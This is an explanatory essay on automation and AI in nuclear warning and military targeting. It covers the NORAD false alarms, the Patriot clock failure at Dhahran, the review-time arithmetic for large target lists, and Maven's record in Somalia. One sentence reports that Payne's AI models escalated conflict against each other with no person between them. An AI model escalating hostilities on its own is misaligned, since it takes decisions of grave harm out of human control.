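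Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They credited backup systems, constant training, leaders who put safety first and staff who learn from small errors.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested both theories against American nuclear history in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He concluded that Perrow's theory explained it better, although the lack of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the Berkeley group. He found many dangerous incidents in the records. On 28 October 1962, for example, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba. Its operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Sagan also thought officials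 learned too little from these incidents, because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than the organisation.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 give Sagan considerable support. Before the November 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterward, the government paid $16 million for a separate test site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). The displays of 28 May 1980 lasted only about six seconds. They led to an investigation, but it didn't prevent the longer alarm six days later.

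Evidence also supports the Berkeley group. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so its staff had apparently learned something from the November 1979 false alarm. After the June alarm, NORAD changed the test message and gave its staff a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which they had been unable to see. GAO judged that both failures had been preventable.

Perrow's theory explains why the alarms began, but the Berkeley group's ideas better explain why they ended. Satellites and radars provided separate evidence, and trained people knew how to compare it with the displays. The comparison took time, which is why coupling matters. In the late 1970s American planners adopted the option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. Blair argued that this weakened the safeguard of confirming the attack first. In Perrow's terms, it coupled warning more tightly to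 launch.

### What a machine in Petrov's place would need

The satellite system's computer had already classified the signal in Petrov's bunker as a launch, and the system's designers were proud that computers made this assessment. A better machine would need several things that Petrov had and the computer lacked.

Software assessing the alarm would have to take into account that the warning system was new. It can discount a sensor that has often been wrong, but a new sensor has no long record. Somebody would have to give the software information about unfinished work and the engineers' doubts, and an organisation keen to declare its system ready has a motive to leave these out.

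The software would also need some idea of what a real attack looks like. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train it on simulations, which contain assumptions about the enemy. Petrov assumed that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles. This helped him doubt a warning of five, but it would have misled him in November 1979, when the false warning came from a simulation of a large attack. Software trained on similar simulations might have classified that one as a real attack with great confidence. The random missile counts of June 1980 would have been much easier to reject.

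Finally, the machine's owners would have to let it withhold a report, or at least mark it as probably false. Petrov could disagree with the system and answer for his decision afterwards. Podvig suggests that in 1980 it might have helped if the operators' checklist had let them say they didn't trust the display. Software that can output only "attack" or "no attack" has the same problem. Its owners would also set its threshold for reporting an attack, and in 1983 the Soviet leadership might well have set it low.

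### Would AI filter false alarms better?

AI could shorten some false alarms. On 3 June 1980, software could have detected in seconds that the missiles appeared only in messages from NORAD, that the command posts were receiving different numbers and that 220 missiles had supposedly landed without an explosion. Software in Savitsky's position would not have been blinded or frightened as he was. A classifier trained on years of satellite data might better distinguish reflected sunlight from a rocket's exhaust.

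Simpler measures would have provided much of this benefit. After the June alarms, SAC's duty officer received orders to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data under most conditions before alerting the crews. A basic program could make the same comparison.

AI could also make a false alarm harder to end. The officers of 1980 knew roughly what the numbers on their screens meant and where they came from. Podvig asks what would have happened if an AI system had given them an assessment of the whole situation instead. A call to NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment. Disagreement between command posts was one of the clues in June 1980 that the alarm was false, but if every post had used the same model, they might have agreed on a wrong answer.

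The argument for keeping people involved is that one of them may refuse to believe the machine, though people don't do this reliably. On 6 June, three days after the first false alarm, SAC followed its procedure again. On B-59, the danger came from a person, Savitsky. Someone judging an alarm, like someone approving a strike, needs evidence the software hasn't processed and needs to know they won't be punished for reasonable doubt.

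AI is best used here as an additional check that can flag an alarm as doubtful but can't start a launch or hide the original sensor data. It could list the conflicts between sensors and suggest what to look at next. But if leaders come to trust this check, they may decide it is safe to launch on a warning that has passed it, and a rare error would then be far more dangerous than any of the alarms of 1980.

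### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under an American defence law of December 2024, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. Russia joined neither international statement.

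These are statements of policy, and no inspector can check what software another country uses. The statement by Biden and Xi also covers only the decision, not the warning on which a president would base it. The 2022 pledge does cover information, but under its wording a person who reads out a computer's conclusion might count as human involvement. The alarm of 3 June 1980 would have been compatible with all three commitments, because people were involved at every step.

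### Why surviving the near misses proves little

All four alarms ended without nuclear war, but we cannot tell from this whether the safeguards were excellent or the world was lucky. An alarm that led to nuclear war would not appear on a list of near misses, and there might be nobody left to write one.

Luck could explain a fairly long record of false alarms that ended without war. If there were 20 dangerous false alarms and each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, all 20 would still end safely about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The real number of alarms is unknown, and the Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* points out that the known cases are only a fraction of the total. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of computer faults that produced false information, though its staff thought there were two or three a year.

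The record also makes doubt look more reliable than it is. No warning of a nuclear missile attack has ever been real, so an officer who dismissed every one without checking it would have been right every time. The same habit can be disastrous when an attack is real. On 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, which were Japanese planes on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told the operators not to worry because he was expecting American bombers.

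We can learn more about each alarm by asking how far it got and what would have stopped it next. In June 1980 several barriers remained, including the sensors, the senior commanders and the president. On B-59 the known barriers were a blocked stairway and Arkhipov, who was on only one of the four submarines. Commands can also test their crews with drills that mix simulated attacks with false signals, and count how often crews miss an attack or believe a false signal. They would have to keep these drills off the live system, because a simulated attack caused the 1979 alarm.

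## Speed, volume and repeated errors

The officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1980 judged one warning at a time. A targeting staff in a large air campaign may have to judge a thousand targets in a day, and the same software may have helped select or describe all of them. The number of mistakes depends partly on how often the software is wrong and partly on whether its errors come one at a time or all together.

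### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose commanders approve 1,000 targets, and each approval has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. They will make 10 mistakes on average (1,000 × 0.01). The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about 3 (√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1). Fewer than one such campaign in 500 would have more than 20 mistakes.

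Now suppose the only danger is a common-cause error, a single software fault that has a 1 per cent chance of making all 1,000 targets wrong. The average is still 10 mistakes per campaign, but 99 campaigns in 100 would have none and the other would have 1,000.

A real fault is more likely to affect every target of a certain kind, such as barracks that have become clinics, than every target on the list. But even a weak correlation between errors makes their total number vary much more. If the errors on any two targets have a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)), where *n* is the number of targets and *p* is the chance of error on each. Raising *r* from 0 to 0.01 increases the standard deviation from about 3 to more than 10.

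People's errors aren't independent either. In 1988 every American ship in the Gulf had the same order to assume that aircraft from Iran were hostile, and in 1999 several databases had the same outdated address for the Chinese embassy. Shared software adds to this problem when it replaces judgments that would otherwise have differed.

An advantage of a shared fault is that a single correction can remove it everywhere. The software will also repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so a test that includes those conditions can find it before a war. A good record is weak reassurance, since 99 out of 100 campaigns in the example would look flawless.

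Speed leaves less chance to stop a campaign after its first mistakes. Suppose a fault causes mistakes in 2 per cent of targets and investigators need three days to confirm it. By then, a campaign attacking 20 targets a day will have made about 1 such mistake, while one attacking 1,000 a day will have made about 60. The faster campaign should produce signs of trouble sooner, but somebody still has to investigate them. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon took almost three weeks to acknowledge its mistake about one car.

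### Under ten minutes for each target

A headquarters with 20 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, has 9,600 minutes of review time a day (20 × 8 × 60). If it reviews 1,000 targets a day, it has 9.6 minutes for each, assuming no breaks or meetings. If two people have to review every target separately, each person has less than 5 minutes per target.

If a proper check takes half an hour, the 20 reviewers can complete 320 a day. To check all 1,000, the headquarters would have to use 63 reviewers or spread the attacks over more than three days. The opening attack on Iran, which included Minab, did not allow for that delay.

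Kahn and colleagues cite research that American units using Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Staff could use the time saved to check targets, but if commanders use it to attack more of them, reviewers will have more targets to check and less time for each. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The arithmetic supports their concern, at least for campaigns of this size.

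Reviewers could concentrate on doubtful cases by giving the 100 riskiest targets an hour each, which would still leave 4 minutes for each of the other 900. This approach fails if the software ranks the risks using the same bad information that produced the error. For example, a school still labeled as a military site would look like a routine target.

A random sample protects better against a common fault than against independent errors. If a fault has spoiled 5 per cent of the list, reviewers who examine 50 targets thoroughly have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one bad target (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). They can then hold the whole list and look for the cause. The same sample is nearly useless against independent errors at a rate of 1 per cent, because reviewers would catch only about one in twenty of them and would learn little about the others from finding one.

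### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time.

When a Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the software uses the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The system then processes only signals from that area, called the range gate. If the missile appears there, the system confirms and tracks it.

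The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as one-third does in decimal. The computer stored 0.1 in only 24 bits, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tenth it counted. In 100 hours it counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error grew to about a third of a second (3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34).

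| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres |
| 48 | 0.1648 seconds | 330 metres |
| 100 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours, the radar would be looking in the wrong place, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's distances assume a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere, GAO gives a typical Scud speed of 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres, which was still far too much.

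A clock that is wrong by a third of a second can still measure a short interval well, because both readings contain nearly the same error and it cancels out. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the error didn't cancel out in the Patriot system. Programmers had written a more accurate time conversion but inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The program therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, leaving an accumulated error that would have nearly cancelled out if both times had been converted the old way.

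The Army had several chances to prevent the failure. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the systems down. The Israelis did use recorders, and on 11 February they gave the Army data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The system would lose its target at a shift of 50 per cent, which by simple proportion would take 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit, and they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

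The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without giving a figure. The Seattle Times (1991) reported that technicians considered the problem minor and sent no alert, which GAO's later account corrects. But the warning helped the crew little more than no alert would have, because they couldn't tell from it that 100 hours was too long. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

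Patriot batteries with the same software could not reliably back one another up, because the error grew at the same rate in each. A second battery at the airfield was out of service that evening, according to *February 25th Attack on Dhahran*, an account reposted on the forum Metabunk. It would have helped only if it had been working and its crew had restarted it recently. Restarting the batteries at different times would have kept them from failing together.

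Human approval could not have corrected this error. Early in the war, Patriots fired at false targets without soldiers taking part in the decision. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, units later changed to a manual mode that let operators decide whether to fire. Operators could then refuse a mistaken launch, but at Dhahran the system had no track for them to act on.

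Correct software might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because a Patriot that tracked the Scud could still have missed it. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Ding's argument about buying software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2025) that investigators should look much further back than the day of an accident. Armed forces often buy software in a fixed sequence called the waterfall model. Officials set the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and then soldiers test it. By the time the soldiers can object, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

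In Ding's account, this can cause accidents in three ways. Designers may produce a confusing display or awkward controls. Hawley, the engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews, told Ding that one early interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded it anyway, because it had already spent the money. Developers may also fail to foresee how soldiers will use a system, as happened at Dhahran. And even when soldiers find a fault, it may be too late for developers to fix it cheaply.

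Ding tests this against four cases, including the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In the third, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Ding contrasts these three cases with a fourth, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, where developers could revise the software while people were using it.

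Perrow and the Berkeley researchers, discussed in the previous section, concentrate on how an organisation runs a dangerous system. Ding's theory adds the question of who designed the system and for whom, which they largely leave out. This approach suits Dhahran, because the Patriot's original designers expected it to stay in one place for a few hours and shoot at Soviet aircraft, but in Saudi Arabia the Army kept batteries in fixed positions and ran them for days.

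Ding goes too far, however, when he says that a better organisational culture could not have prevented the disaster. The Army had the Israeli data for two weeks before the disaster. A message telling crews to restart their systems every eight hours would have been enough, and would have required no new software.

Frequent updates don't fully solve the problem either. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and Skeel's account shows that a partial change can create a new fault. The risk may be greater with machine learning, because retraining a model on new images can change how it classifies old ones. Developers need to repeat earlier tests after every update. They can also send the update to a few units first, which limits the damage if it is faulty but delays the fix for the other units. Delay mattered at Dhahran, where the corrected software arrived the day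 after the Scud attack.

### What the 2010 stock market crash can teach

A program can behave as its designers intended and still cause problems when it interacts with other programs. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered much of the loss within minutes.

According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, a fund had started a program to sell about 4.1 billion dollars' worth of futures contracts, which track the value of a share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and then sold them to one another. These trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few traders really wanted to buy. In one 14-second period, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts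 but together added only about 200 to their holdings.

The exchange's software then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise. Afterwards, exchanges cancelled thousands of share trades made at absurd prices, some at a penny a share. The regulators' explanation is not the only one. The futures exchange disputed how much the fund's order mattered, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with false orders.

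Two automated forces could react to each other in a similar way. If one side's drones move closer whenever they detect more radar activity, and the other side's air defences switch on more radars whenever drones approach, each response triggers another. Both programs would be following their instructions, and neither government would have decided to escalate.

The analogy is also limited because trading programs could exchange thousands of contracts in seconds, while a military strike needs people to approve it, crews to carry it out and time for the weapon to arrive. A decision-support system that ranks targets for an officer is therefore much less likely to enter such a loop than air defences in automatic mode or groups of autonomous drones. Payne's models escalated against each other without a person between them, but they took turns and could change course.

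If a loop did start in war, it would be harder to stop than one in a market. An exchange can halt every trader at once, so nobody loses by pausing. In war, a side that pauses alone may lose aircraft or ground to one that doesn't, and it can't see whether the enemy's software has also stopped. A missile strike also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

Each side can limit its own systems, for example by requiring a person to approve further attacks after a set number of shots. Governments can also agree in advance on hotlines and on zones that automated weapons must avoid. According to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons failed to agree in November 2026 to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, after Russia objected. They chose instead to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument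 that may not be binding. Either way, the UN's description of an autonomous weapon would exclude decision-support software like Maven.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Researchers have to count many strikes to find out whether AI has changed total civilian harm. The most relevant attempt so far is Shabibi's study of Somalia, mentioned in the first section, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures for the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

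| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

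That second increase is uncertain. About 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, compared with a little over 30 of the 153 later ones. With so few cases, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. A single strike on a crowded house can also considerably change the average number of deaths.

American policy changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The White House would neither confirm nor deny this. According to Shabibi's study, the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

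The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict rules with loose ones. The surge in American strikes also began before Maven. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes between the rule change and the end of 2017, more than in the previous five years combined.

Later figures also suggest that policy largely determines the number of strikes. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 48 strikes during Joe Biden's four years as president and at least 207 in the first year and a half of Trump's second term. The military was expanding its use of Maven under both presidents. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 American and coalition air operations in four countries. The review likewise linked civilian casualties to the rules on authorising strikes and on acceptable harm.

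Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, so it may have led to some of the extra strikes. If so, adjusting for the number of strikes would remove part of Maven's effect. The early software was also less than 30 per cent accurate, and sometimes less than 10 per cent, in new terrain and uncertain conditions. Developers had first trained it on footage from Somalia, however, and Shabibi doesn't say that these figures apply there.

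The counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths across the whole campaign, while American forces have confirmed five. The study's two periods alone total at least 104, more than the low estimate of 91, so the study presumably uses newer data or different standards for including a death. Airwars relies on local reports, which may miss deaths in remote areas or count a fighter as a civilian. The military can count dead civilians as combatants, and looser targeting rules may lead it to do so more often.

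The figures are therefore good evidence against a visible benefit from Maven in Somalia, but only weak evidence that it increased harm.

### How AI could still reduce harm

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company gave no figures, but the idea is plausible because software could detect people near a target whom analysts had missed, and check target lists against public maps.

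Advocates usually have the harm from each strike in mind, while Airwars also counts the total. Both can be right, because harm per strike can fall while total harm rises. If software cut civilian deaths per strike by 30 per cent and commanders doubled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by 40 per cent (0.7 × 2 = 1.4). With the same 30 per cent cut, total deaths would fall only if the number of strikes grew by less than about 43 per cent (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

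Even a higher total might not mean that AI had made the war worse for civilians. The extra strikes could shorten the fighting or replace a ground assault that would have killed more people. They could also prolong the war by making it seem easy to sustain. A count of deaths from airstrikes wouldn't show which of these had happened.

### The data that would decide the matter

The Pentagon would first have to record whether Maven proposed each target, only helped prepare the strike, or played no part. It would also have to record the rules in force, the time spent on review and the targets that officers rejected. Independent investigators could then check the civilian harm without knowing which strikes used the software.

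Researchers would learn most by comparing strikes of the same kind, under the same rules and in the same months. If some units received the software before others, researchers could compare them with the later ones. In a safer experiment, every target would receive the normal human review and a random half would also go through an automated search for civilians, so no target would lose a protection it already had.

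Such an experiment would need about 900 strikes in each group to detect, by the usual statistical standards, a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share that harm civilians. Somalia had only 217 strikes across both periods. The war on Iran, with more than 13,000 targets, offers enough cases if the military kept the records and investigators can reach the sites.

Researchers could start by running the software on video from past strikes, including some that killed civilians and some that did not, and counting the people it finds and the false warnings it gives. This would measure detection but not whether an officer would have acted on the warning.

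The public is getting less information about current strikes. Long War Journal reports that US Africa Command no longer gives casualty assessments in some of its announcements, and sometimes does not say where a strike took place. Without a location, an outside investigator may be unable to match a strike with reports of deaths.
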